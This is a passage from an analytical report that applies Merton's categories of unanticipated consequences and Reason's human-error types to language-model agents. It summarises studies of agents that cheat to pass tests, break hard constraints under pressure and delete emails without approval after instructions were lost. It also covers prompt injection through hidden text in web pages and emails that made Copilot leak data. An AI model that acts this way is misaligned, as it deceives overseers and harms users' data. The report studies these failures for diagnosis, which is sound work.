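Alexander's percentages don't show how often pilots make each type of error, because the reports cover only errors that lasted long enough to become a problem. She suggests that slips are rare in the reports because pilots usually catch them early. She describes a supporting experiment in which Carl Martin Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their errors in execution, which are much like slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which are closer to mistakes. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason explains that mistakes are harder to detect because it isn't always obvious what the ideal plan would have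 been. A mistaken action matches the person's plan, so checking it against that plan won't reveal the error.

Yet the pilots in Alexander's sample caught half of their own knowledge-based errors (12 of 24), compared with 3 of the 29 rule-based errors for which she could tell who noticed. Her explanation is that people applying a familiar rule are confident and don't look for evidence against it, while people improvising feel unsure and check. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, rule-based mistakes are the most likely to need somebody else to spot them.

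### Matching the remedy to the type

Flying at the wrong altitude was the most common problem in Alexander's sample, with 88 cases: 17 slips, 42 lapses and 29 mistakes. Reason argues that each type needs its own countermeasures. Errors require better information, either in people's heads or in front of them at work, while violations require changes to motives and the organisation.

More training in the task does little to prevent slips, because absent-mindedness comes with being skilled enough to act automatically. Changing the equipment works better. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why so many B-17 bombers crashed on landing. He found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and that busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. He attached a small rubber wheel to one control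 and a wedge to the other. According to Read and colleagues, errors of this kind almost disappeared after such changes.

The remedy for lapses is to provide a reminder when and where the step is due and to reduce interruptions. Interruptions caused 20 of the lapses in Alexander's sample and none of the slips. She recommends stricter rules against distracting pilots at busy moments.

The remedy for a rule-based mistake depends on how the rule failed. A bad rule, as at Clapham, needs replacing. When people apply a good rule in the wrong place, they need to learn its exceptions, and the countersigns need to be easy to see. People who make knowledge-based mistakes need a better understanding of how the system works. Being able to try things out safely also helps, since trial and error is, according to Reason, usually the only way to solve a truly new problem.

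None of this would stop a technician who knows the rule and has decided to break it. The organisation then has to find out why breaking it seemed worthwhile. Supervisors may be ignoring the rule themselves, or the job may be impossible to finish on time without breaking it.

### The systems critique of "human error"

Many safety researchers object to centring investigations on the person's error. Accidents usually also depend on latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers have built into a system and that do no harm until something else goes wrong. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) argues that when hospitals blame an individual, the contributing factors stay in place and the same error is likely to happen again. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, David Woods and Richard Cook write that people who see an erratic individual as the cause usually want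 that person removed, and call for retraining, more effort from everybody else, and more procedures and automation.

Read and colleagues argue that people use "human error" for a cause, a process and the resulting harm, and that investigators who treat it as a cause tend to stop looking once they have found an error. Hindsight makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Investigators also concentrate on front-line workers, partly because written procedures make it easy to judge them, while a manager's decision from years before is hard to trace. Some accidents may involve no error, because the system as a whole can drift past the point where it is safe even when everyone does their job normally.

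There is good evidence that the situation matters more than the individual in at least some cases. Reason cites British studies of trains that passed signals at danger, which found that a very large proportion of the incidents happened at a small number of signals. This suggests that those signals were hard to see or badly placed. If careless drivers had been the main problem, the incidents should have been spread more evenly along the lines.

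Reason himself agrees with much of the critique. He once compared errors to mosquitoes, which an organisation can swat one at a time or deal with by draining the swamp where they breed. Read and colleagues accept that the idea of error is useful in psychology for describing behaviour that departs from what a person intended or expected. The two sides disagree mostly about what investigators should do with that description. Read and colleagues want investigators to reject error as a cause of accidents and to study the whole system, including how it works on an ordinary day.

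The best reply is that an error type still describes the last event in a causal chain, the act that turned a latent condition into an accident. Read and colleagues would dispute that accidents form a chain, because they think accidents emerge from interactions too complex to arrange in a sequence. But investigators often need to understand the act to find the condition behind it. The B-17's identical switches were a design fault, and Chapanis could identify it as the cause because he knew that the pilots had the right plan but moved the wrong control. If they had believed that the wheels should be up for landing, putting a rubber wheel on the switch would have made no difference.

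## Where do the two schemes overlap and where do they differ?

Merton's sources explain why someone did not foresee a consequence, while the error types describe what went wrong in an act. An investigator can often label the same event under both schemes, so it helps to know which labels can apply together.

The table below is the author's own, as nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It assumes that the act had a consequence the actor did not foresee. "All" means that every act of that type fits Merton's description of the source, and "some" means that only some do. A dash means that the source doesn't account for acts of that type, although the source and the act may both contribute to the same accident.

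| | Slip | Lapse | Rule-based mistake | Knowledge-based mistake | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ignorance** | – | – | Some | Some | Some |
| **Merton's error** | All | Unclear | All | All | Some |
| **Immediacy of interest** | – | – | Some | Some | Some |
| **Basic values** | – | – | – | – | Some |
| **Self-defeating prediction** | – | – | – | – | – |

### Merton's error covers most of the error types

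In Merton's scheme, error can occur in any phase of an action, so it includes nearly all the failures that human-error taxonomies divide into separate types. A slip is faulty execution. In a rule-based mistake, the person misjudges the situation or chooses the wrong course of action. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person works from a poor model of the situation and wrongly infers what will happen. The doctor who wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 and the doctor who used the wrong formula both made what Merton would call an error, but a clearer prescription form would help only the first.

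It is unclear where lapses fit in Merton's scheme because he never mentions forgetting. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, people can omit a necessary action at four stages. They may leave it out of the plan, forget the intention before the time comes, skip the step while acting, or fail to notice afterwards that it is missing. Merton's phases leave no interval between choosing an action and carrying it out when the actor would have to remember it. A coder could stretch "faulty execution" to cover a forgotten step, but the label would not show that the cause was forgetting. This gap matters because Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent errors, and many of them are lapses.

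Only some violations involve Merton's error. Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* uses "misvention" (mistaken circumvention) for breaking a good rule after wrongly judging it safe to do so. Other violations rest on good judgement. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure sent the crew to an area in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, but a group of divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

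Merton also puts habit under error, where the human-error types usefully separate slips from rule-based mistakes. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells how Reason became interested in the subject in the early 1970s, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. This was a slip, because he never planned to do it. The family doctor who mistakes meningitis for flu makes a rule-based mistake. Merton's account of habit fits the doctor better, because the doctor assumes that what worked before will work again, while Reason made no such assumption.

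Habit can also lead to violations. A worker who takes a forbidden shortcut and comes to no harm is likely to take it again, until it becomes routine.

### Ignorance is not the same as a knowledge-based mistake

Merton's category of ignorance overlaps only partly with the knowledge-based mistake, despite the similar names. Someone with no rule that fits the situation may have all the relevant facts and still reason badly. Ignorance can also lead to a rule-based mistake, as when an agent applies an ordinary rule and takes a database's address from a mislabelled settings file.

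Slips and lapses don't come from ignorance. The doctor who wrote 5 knew the right dose was 0.5, and the nurse who gave a dose late knew when it was due.

A person who commits a violation knows the rule but may not know what it prevents. In Reason's account, the Chernobyl operators shut down one safety system after another, apparently without understanding the reactor's basic physics.

### Immediacy of interest: a narrow plan or a knowing violation?

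Someone in a hurry may make more slips and lapses, but these errors don't fit Merton's category of immediacy of interest. That category covers people who choose an act without considering some of its consequences, and someone who presses the wrong key didn't choose that act.

It is harder to say when a narrow plan is a mistake. Massaiu (2006) points out in *Human error and models of behaviour* that a plan can achieve a sub-goal without serving the overall goal. Suppose a company wants its computers ready for the afternoon's trials, and its agent frees disk space by deleting the only backups. The plan achieved the sub-goal of freeing space, but it was a mistake when judged by everything the company wanted. The mistake is rule-based if the agent applied a stock rule such as "delete the largest old files", and knowledge-based if it worked out a new way to make room.

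If the agent also knew of a rule against deleting backups, it committed a violation. Whether Merton's source applies then depends on what the agent expected to happen. Reason gives two explanations for why people at Chernobyl, and on a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open in 1987, broke rules as if nothing could go wrong. They may have given a rare catastrophe little weight compared with their immediate goals, or they may have been unable to imagine it. Only the second fits Merton, because someone who gives a risk little weight has still foreseen it.

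Recent experiments on agents show the same ambiguity. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write programs to a specification that one of the tests contradicted. Five models cheated to pass the test in 88% of episodes. In their reasoning, they rarely denied that the test and the specification conflicted, which looks like a knowing violation, and the paper compares their justifications to those of human offenders. But when the researchers added one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

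A mistake about priorities would explain that result at least as well. One agent, under no pressure, reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." If this was its real reason, it misapplied a rule that programmers often follow. An agent determined to pass by any means should have kept cheating after the clarifying sentence was added. But the ambiguity may only have given the agents an excuse to cheat, which that sentence took away.

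The case for violation is stronger in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026). After repeated obstacles, agents under pressure began to treat a hard constraint as negotiable so they could still reach the user's goal. When they met the same deadlock without cues of urgency, they refused to go on. They could evidently recognise and obey the constraint, so inability doesn't explain why they broke it. Merton's source applies, though, only if the urgency also kept them from considering the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

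Some evaluators already try to separate carelessness from intent. The scoring guide in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) classifies failing to double-check a vague safety rule as negligence, and gives a worse score for exploiting loopholes in the checks on the agent's work.

### Basic values and self-defeating predictions

Basic values have no counterpart among the error types. Someone who acts on a value does what they meant to do, so the act isn't a slip or lapse. It isn't a mistake either, if their goal was to do their duty whatever the results. Merton's Protestants, for example, worked hard and consumed little, as they intended.

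But a value can lead someone to break a rule. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline, one of whom jumps into a pit and is overcome by poisonous gas. The other has been trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in to save him and is overcome too. Reason calls this a primitive impulse, though one could also see it as a duty to a colleague that kept him from considering anything else. The closest thing to basic values in Reason's scheme is a kind of obedience, in which people follow a rule they recognise as inappropriate because breaking any rule distresses them. This obedience doesn't belong in the violation column, because people are complying.

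The row for self-defeating predictions is empty because the forecast fails through other people's reactions. The economist who predicts a wheat glut may write down the figure he intended, forget nothing and break no rule. If he could have allowed for the farmers' reaction and didn't, he made a mistake, but Merton's category of error already covers that. If every possible forecast would prove false, he couldn't have made a correct one by taking more care.

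### Bad results without any error

A full comparison would need another column for acts that involve neither error nor violation. Reason's definition of error excludes failures caused by chance. In an example that Darby quotes, a pedestrian hit by falling space debris fails to cross the street but has made no error. Conversely, a golfer whose badly hit ball bounces off a tree onto the green still hasn't played the shot correctly.

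An agent could be as unlucky as the pedestrian. It might check the name of the test database, list the contents, confirm that nobody needs them and begin the deletion just after another team's program starts storing orders there for the first time. The orders are lost, and Merton can attribute the result to ignorance or chance, but an error coder who looks only at the agent's act has nothing to classify. The same is true when an actor reasonably decides that another check isn't worth the time and turns out to be wrong.

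Coders may be tempted to find an error anyway. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, notes that people typically define organisational failures in retrospect, based partly on the extent of the harm. Reason calls the Piper Alpha crew's obedience "mistaken compliance", although following the emergency procedure may well have been sensible given what they knew.

### Differences of unit, standard and logic

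The unit of classification is a consequence in Merton's scheme and an act in the human-error taxonomies. Massaiu cites an estimate that about one human error in 1,000 has unacceptably severe consequences. At that rate, a researcher studying errors might have 1,000 acts to classify for every one case that a researcher using Merton's list to study disasters would have. A single act can also have several consequences. For example, emptying a database may delete the test data, as expected, but also lose the customers' orders and free some disk space, which are two unanticipated consequences.

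The schemes also differ in that Merton compares what happened with what the actor foresaw, while the error types compare it with what somebody intended. Massaiu shows that "intention" is ambiguous. Norman wrote in 1983 that an inappropriate intention is a mistake and that an action other than the intended one is a slip. In the definition of a mistake, "intention" has to mean the whole plan, but for a slip it means the expected result of an action, such as pressing a particular button. It may also be unclear whose intention counts. If an agent decides to delete every database with "trial" in its name and does so, it has carried out its own intention, though perhaps not its principal's.

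In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind mix the two standards when they classify risks. They say that an AI system makes a "mistake" when it causes harm that its developer didn't intend and that the system didn't know it would cause. If the system knew, they call the case "misalignment". Their "mistake" is closer to Merton's unanticipated consequences than to Reason's "mistake", and it could include what Reason calls a slip. They acknowledge that they define knowing very broadly, so that it covers even an "instinctive" bias learned in training.

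Because of this difference in standards, the error researchers can classify some cases that Merton leaves out. For example, an agent that knowingly deletes the last hour's orders against its instructions has committed what they call a violation.

Finally, Merton allows several factors to contribute to one consequence, whereas Reason's questions are meant to give each error one class. Reason classifies the acts at Chernobyl separately, as mistakes by the people who planned the test, a slip by an operator who let the power fall too low, and then a series of violations. A coder using Merton's list would start from the explosion and could mark several sources at once. In this report's coding, these would be ignorance of the reactor's physics, an immediate interest in finishing the tests while there was still time, and probably a habit of breaking rules without coming to harm.

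*Prescribing errors by junior doctors* showed that Reason's rule of assigning each failure to only one class doesn't always hold in practice. A misvention is, by definition, both a mistake and a violation.

### What an agent would need to have

Applying Merton's list to an agent assumes that the agent has purposes and expectations, and that it would sometimes act differently if it expected a different result. Applying the human-error types assumes that the agent has plans and intentions that last long enough for its actions to depart from them.

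*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some agents built on language models have all of these. Such an agent keeps written files of its beliefs, desires and plans, and its program uses these files to determine its actions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems really have the intentionality or kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It considers an argument that a model's words refer to things in the world, and replies that even if they do, the model may not be referring to them intentionally.

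Classifying failures may not require an answer to that question. Massaiu argues that investigators can infer a person's intentions from outward evidence, and that a goal needn't be conscious to serve as a standard. If so, whether agents have purposes can be partly tested by observing what they do. The cheating experiment is some evidence that they have purposes, since one sentence about priorities changed their behavior.

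The evidence on plans is less favourable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) judged planning only by whether each action was possible and the actions reached the goal, not by the models' explanations. When a model had to write a complete plan in advance, the best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step in a simulated world, the best solved only 40%, and they mostly acted without checking its state. These agents could have read the task description, made a full plan and then carried it out, so the lower score suggests that they often didn't.

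The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far behind today's best, so current agents may plan much better. But an agent that decides on each tool call only when it reaches that step has hardly any plan. It can still misjudge a call, but slips and lapses are departures from a plan, so they hardly apply to it.

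## Do the human error types carry over to a language-model agent?

Rasmussen's three levels describe people. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies them to the automation in aircraft and cars, and finds counterparts for only two. An autopilot that holds a course works at the skill level, because it continuously adjusts the controls in response to a signal. The paper's example of the rule level is MCAS, the system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. The original version acted whenever a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted.

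In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor gave a false reading from the start of the flight. A person watching it would have noticed that the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, which a stalling aircraft can't do, and would have blamed the sensor. This is reasoning at the knowledge level. According to van Paassen and colleagues, a machine would need to keep an up-to-date model of the world, compare it with its goals, and plan by predicting what different actions would do. They found no sign of this even in descriptions of advanced self-driving systems, and concluded that the knowledge level belonged to the operators and designers.

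In their scheme, the counterpart of a rule-based mistake is therefore a design failure. For example, designers fitted a device that opens the cockpit door if the cabin loses pressure. When a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure, the cockpit door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The device worked as built, but its designers had not foreseen the situation.

Agents that plan in words now do something close to what van Paassen and colleagues found missing. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes systems in which a model interprets a goal, plans subtasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises what it does. Before moving the controls, an agent with MCAS's readings could write that the sensor was probably faulty. It could also reason its way to a wrong diagnosis that no designer had built in.

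An agent can go through these steps and still do them badly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing board games mix up positions and give answers that may be right for games in their training data but are wrong for the current board. This resembles Reason's account of people who fill a gap with whatever response is familiar. Like people, an agent can evidently work at the knowledge level with a poor model of its situation.

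### Observation, understanding, decision and action

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the program around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures and fall into four types: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution.

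The three groups are meant to be used together. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that gets an agent to send private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and weak filtering of incoming text is a system factor. The two factors also suggest different remedies, since the developer can improve the filter and the user can block the site.

To illustrate the cognitive errors, they imagine a programming agent adding payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

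- **Observation:** The agent overlooks an existing part of the program and plans to build a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** It misunderstands what a subscription is, and doesn't realise that it needs code to bill customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** It builds its own form for card details when Stripe's ready-made one would be safer.
- **Action execution:** It leaves out suitable error handling when it writes the code.

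Under Reason's questions, the first three are mistakes, because the plan was wrong. The fourth could be a lapse if the agent had planned to handle errors, or a mistake if it never considered them. The full list of cognitive errors has the same ambiguity. It puts a badly structured tool call under action execution, forgetting a goal under decision-making, and inadequate memory capacity under observation. The framework records the stage where an agent failed, but it doesn't distinguish forgetting from choosing badly, and the two need different remedies.

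To use the framework, investigators need the log, information about the system, and information about the tools. The system information includes the model's exact version and change history, settings such as random seeds, and enough access to run it again. The tool information includes the tools' versions, the agent's instructions for using them, how the agent got access, the errors the tools returned, and their state before, during and after the incident. For the emptied database, the tool information would include the settings file as it stood that day.

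Ezell and colleagues link cognitive errors chiefly to the reasoning trace, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. They don't mark the user's prompt as evidence of these errors, which seems an oversight, since investigators need the prompt to tell whether an agent misread the request.

Their own case study shows why these records are needed. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests, which would be a failure of understanding, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. The public reports don't establish which happened.

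Ezell and colleagues say their categories don't imply that an agent has human-like mental states. They describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in outputs or behaviour, and use the categories to suggest hypotheses for investigators to check. This is a good defence of applying human labels to a machine, but observation can't always distinguish one error from another. An agent that never noticed the existing payment code could build exactly the same duplicate as one that noticed the code but misunderstood it, so an investigator has to infer something about the process to tell which error occurred.

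### Where poker-playing agents go wrong

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tried to find the point at which an agent's action departs from its reasoning. Language models played simulated Texas Hold'em poker against one another. In each decision, a player has to compare two numbers. The *equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand, and the *pot odds* are the chance at which paying to stay in would break even:

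pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Wang's rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

Wang first checked whether the models carried out their stated decisions. When the models wrote the decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program searched the free text for the decision instead, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, because the program often extracted an option the model had mentioned only in passing. An investigator who searches a log for phrases like "should raise" could make the same error and count many slips that never happened.

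Wang next checked whether the decision followed from the reasoning. In a separate run of 150 hands, Haiku had to write out its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision each time. Of its 1,928 complete answers, 62.1% matched the action the rule gave with an equity calculated by simulation. Of the 731 that didn't match, 653 were clear enough to interpret. Wang ran the same test on DeepSeek for 200 hands.

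| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable errors | 653 | 466 |
| Wrong inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline cases | 28.8% | 40.1% |

"Wrong inputs" means the model's equity estimate differed from the simulated equity by more than 0.15. In the misapplied cases, the model gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then made a decision that didn't follow from them. In one, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but chose to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

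Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5% of 218) were too cautious. If the model had been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. The equity was on average 0.19 above the level at which the rule required a raise, so most of these errors were not close calls.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Giving models the rule without asking them to show their work had not reliably helped. Gemini deviated most from the rule when the rule was in its instructions.

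These results come from one game, and the models are small or far behind today's best. Writing out the steps may also have changed how they played, and only 62% of DeepSeek's responses included the labelled answer. Haiku and DeepSeek still differ enough to suggest that coders shouldn't assume one model's mix of errors holds for another.

### Is breaking a rule one has just stated a slip or a mistake?

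Haiku's misapplications can reasonably be called slips. The model had the right numbers and the right rule, so if the rule was its plan, its action departed from a sound plan. The consistent caution doesn't rule this out, because human slips can also lean consistently towards whatever is habitual.

But in Reason's scheme a slip is an action that doesn't go as planned, and Haiku announced a call and then called. It went wrong earlier, in getting from the rule to the decision. Telling Haiku to follow the procedure also halved the problem, which counts against a slip because such reminders do little for absent-minded people. Haiku's remark about marginal strength suggests that it mistook a weak-looking hand for an exception to the rule, which would make the failure a rule-based mistake.

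Haiku may even have committed a violation, setting aside a rule it knew it was supposed to follow because it preferred a safer action. Good poker players don't raise every time their equity is slightly above the pot odds, and Wang describes the rule as a simplified reference. In the example Wang prints, Haiku's explanation comes after its decision, so the explanation may justify the decision without having caused it.

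"Rule-based mistake" seems the best label when a coder has to choose one, because it requires the fewest assumptions about the model's attitude to the rule. "Slip" fits the much rarer cases, between 0.7% and 1.8%, in which the action contradicted the decision.

Even so, "rule-based mistake" covers two kinds of error that are important to distinguish in models. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) separates triggering errors, where a model picks the wrong rule, from execution errors, where it picks the right rule but applies it wrongly. The error of Reason's doctor, who mistakes meningitis for flu, resembles the first kind, and Haiku's error resembles the second. Other researchers call the second kind the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this gap by having a model calculate a score for each option and then checking whether it picks the option with the highest score.

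The remedies differ too. The remedy for a model that picks the wrong rule is to help it recognise the situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model can write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, and that developers can avoid this by having an ordinary program run the algorithm. This fix changes the equipment, as Chapanis's rubber wheel did.

### Instruction files as stored rules

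Many agents now load reusable instruction files with procedures, examples and checklists for a type of task. Developers call these files "skills", but in Rasmussen's terms they are closer to stored rules. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 125 task failures that they traced to such files.

They compared pairs of runs that had the same task, model (Claude Opus 4.6), surrounding program and automatic test, and differed only in the instruction file. If the agent failed with one file but passed with another, or with none, they treated the first file as a possible cause. They then removed duplicates and doubtful cases, inspected the rest by hand and agreed on one cause for each.

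Only two of the 125 failures came from a file that should not have been used for the task. In 86, the file was about the right subject but led the agent to do required work wrongly, leave it out, or run out of time. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place. The remaining 13 involved the wrong software environment. In one of these, the agent found that the project's copy of a program was outdated, installed a newer copy elsewhere, and tested its work against that, but the official test used the old copy.

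Most of these failures closely match Reason's misapplied good rules. The file's advice would have suited many similar tasks, but each task had a requirement that made it an exception. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents often took a file's defaults and examples for requirements. In one case, an agent asked to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP divided correctly but didn't multiply by 100. Some of the other failures fit Reason's bad rules better, such as the five in which the file called for software that didn't work in the task's environment.

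The 36 omissions show why the comparison runs are useful. One task required several settings to be adjustable, including the choice of model. The file's example covered all of them except the model, and the agent omitted the same one. The comparison runs suggest that this was a rule-based mistake, and the remedy is to correct the example. From the log alone, it would have looked like a lapse.

The method can't prove that the file caused the failure in every case, because an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time for no obvious reason. In 87 of the 125 cases, the comparison was with a different file, so those cases don't show that the agent would have done better with no file. Because the study was designed to collect failures, its figures don't show how often instruction files cause harm.

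They also found 182 cases in which the agent passed the test but used far more time or computing than in the comparison run, most often because it checked its work excessively. Under Reason's questions, these cases don't count as errors if the goal was only to finish the task.

### Are malformed tool calls slips?

The most obvious counterpart of a slip is a malformed tool call, where the agent chooses the right action but writes the request in a form the tool can't accept. One way to test whether an invalid call was a slip is to run the call the agent evidently meant. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) scored the same attempts twice, once with invalid calls rejected and once with each carried out as the corresponding ordinary call. When several tools had been merged into one, carrying out the invalid calls raised the success rate by 69 percentage points for one model and by 15 to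 38 points for three others. Typically, the model had used a tool's original name instead of the merged tool's name. That error looks very much like a slip, and a little like the bus driver's error of taking his usual route.

Other malformed calls fail the test. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 100 tool calls by diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Only 14% of the calls were correct after simple repairs to the format, so the bad format had mostly accompanied a bad choice.

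Human slips are also occasional, while a model may get the same format wrong every time. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that small models' format failures persisted at different levels of output randomness. A person who filled in a form wrongly every time probably wouldn't know how to fill it in, so the error would be a mistake rather than a slip.

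Constrained decoding, a technique that prevents a model from writing anything outside the required format, eliminated the format failures in all five models. It did not fix failures of meaning, such as omitting a call the task needed. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it did not improve the accuracy of two models that already wrote valid calls.

A malformed call is a slip only if the intended call would have been right. Such slips are usually harmless, because the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. The dangerous slip is a valid call that differs from what the agent had decided to do, such as the right command with the live database's name in it by mistake. The closest measure of these slips is how often Wang's poker players contradicted their own decisions. If an agent did that on 0.7% of its steps, and the steps were independent, it would have an even chance of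 doing so at least once within 99 steps, or within 39 steps at a rate of 1.8%.

Steps may not be independent, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, but the models still failed when the task was long. They were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier errors were in the context window. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it.

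### Are lost instructions lapses?

The counterpart of a lapse would be an instruction that an agent loses in compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on a reported case in which an agent deleted emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

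The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains much of the failure but not all of it. In at least one session, the summary had dropped the instruction and also misstated the task as deleting spam.

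An instruction missing from an agent's summary doesn't prove that a lapse caused the failure. The agents that Salle and colleagues studied began to break the rules against cheating before the first compaction. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule could even cause the omission, because an agent already breaking it may have little reason to repeat it in a summary. A coder therefore has to check whether the agent first broke the rule before or after the summary left it out.

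Compaction also differs from human forgetting. A nurse who forgets to give a dose usually still has the intention in memory, and a brief cue can bring it back. Once compaction has left an instruction out of the summary, a vague reminder to follow the earlier rules does not help the model recover it. This is more like a change of shift in which the outgoing nurse leaves an instruction out of the notes. The omission is a lapse for the agent as a whole, but the model that continues from the summary is acting on incomplete information, which Merton would call ignorance.

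Models also have a kind of lapse that is closer to the human one, where they overlook an instruction that is still in the context window. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether three models would obey an instruction about format while also answering other questions. They obeyed less often as the extra work increased, and with five arithmetic problems, compliance fell by 17 to 20 percentage points. It fell most for instructions about the end of the answer, such as closing with a set phrase, and hardly at all for prohibitions such as "use no commas". People similarly find it harder to remember something they must do later than something they are doing continuously.

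Making the instruction prominent and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. This was often higher than compliance with no extra work, so part of the improvement probably came from clearer wording rather than reduced forgetting.

Not every missed step is a lapse, however. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents carried out deferred tasks at the right moment during a simulated week. The best setup scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary actions. Agents did far worse when they had to check a source such as email to learn that a task was due, and the best setup for these tasks completed only 15.8% of them. An agent that never checks the inbox may remember the task but not know that it is due.

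### Counterparts and how to check them

These experiments suggest testing a label by changing one thing and seeing whether the failure disappears. The counterparts and checks in this table are the author's proposals.

| Human type | Counterpart in an agent | Evidence for the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | A tool call that differs from the one the agent had decided on | The intended call would have worked |
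| Lapse | An instruction the agent received and later lost or overlooked | The agent obeyed it earlier, and restating it restores compliance |
| Rule-based mistake | A stock procedure or instruction file that doesn't fit the task | The agent succeeds without the procedure, or once it knows the exception |
| Knowledge-based mistake | A wrong conclusion about a situation that no stock procedure covers | The agent succeeds when it has the correct facts or a better explanation of how the system works |
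| Violation | A departure from a rule that the agent has in its context and has acknowledged | The agent still breaks the rule after the principal makes clear that it applies |

None of these checks is conclusive. For example, restating an instruction could also stop a violation if it made the agent take the rule more seriously. The checks work best alongside evidence about what was in the context window at the time.

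### Does one model have different levels?

A more basic objection is that a language model produces every word by passing the text through the same layers of the same network, whether it is writing a careful diagnosis or a routine file name. The levels are supposed to reflect different kinds of control in people, but in a model, "rule level" and "knowledge level" may only describe whether the task looked familiar to the person classifying the error.

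The best reply is that Rasmussen's operator also had only one brain, and her level depended on how she used the dial's reading. Whether the levels apply to an agent depends on whether it can handle the same task in different ways and whether its errors change when it does.

Some evidence suggests that the human error types do carry over. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task needed a tool with whether they actually called one. In one version of the Qwen3 model, correct judgment without the right action was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In a version trained to reason before answering, the difference was only 1.96 points. The tasks were the same, so the change must have come from the model. But this doesn't show that one network has two levels, because the two versions were also trained differently.

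Other researchers have examined models' internal activity. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found one pattern that indicated whether a tool was necessary and another that indicated whether the model would call it. The two partly overlapped in the middle layers but were nearly independent in the late layers, just before the model wrote its next word. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that information about a game's hidden state was still readable in the layers where the model formed its action, even when the model didn't use it well.

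Judgment and action can therefore diverge within a single network, which supports separating planning errors from execution errors. This is weaker evidence for the three levels, because two patterns can be nearly independent without belonging to different kinds of control, and researchers can sometimes read information from a network that the network doesn't use.

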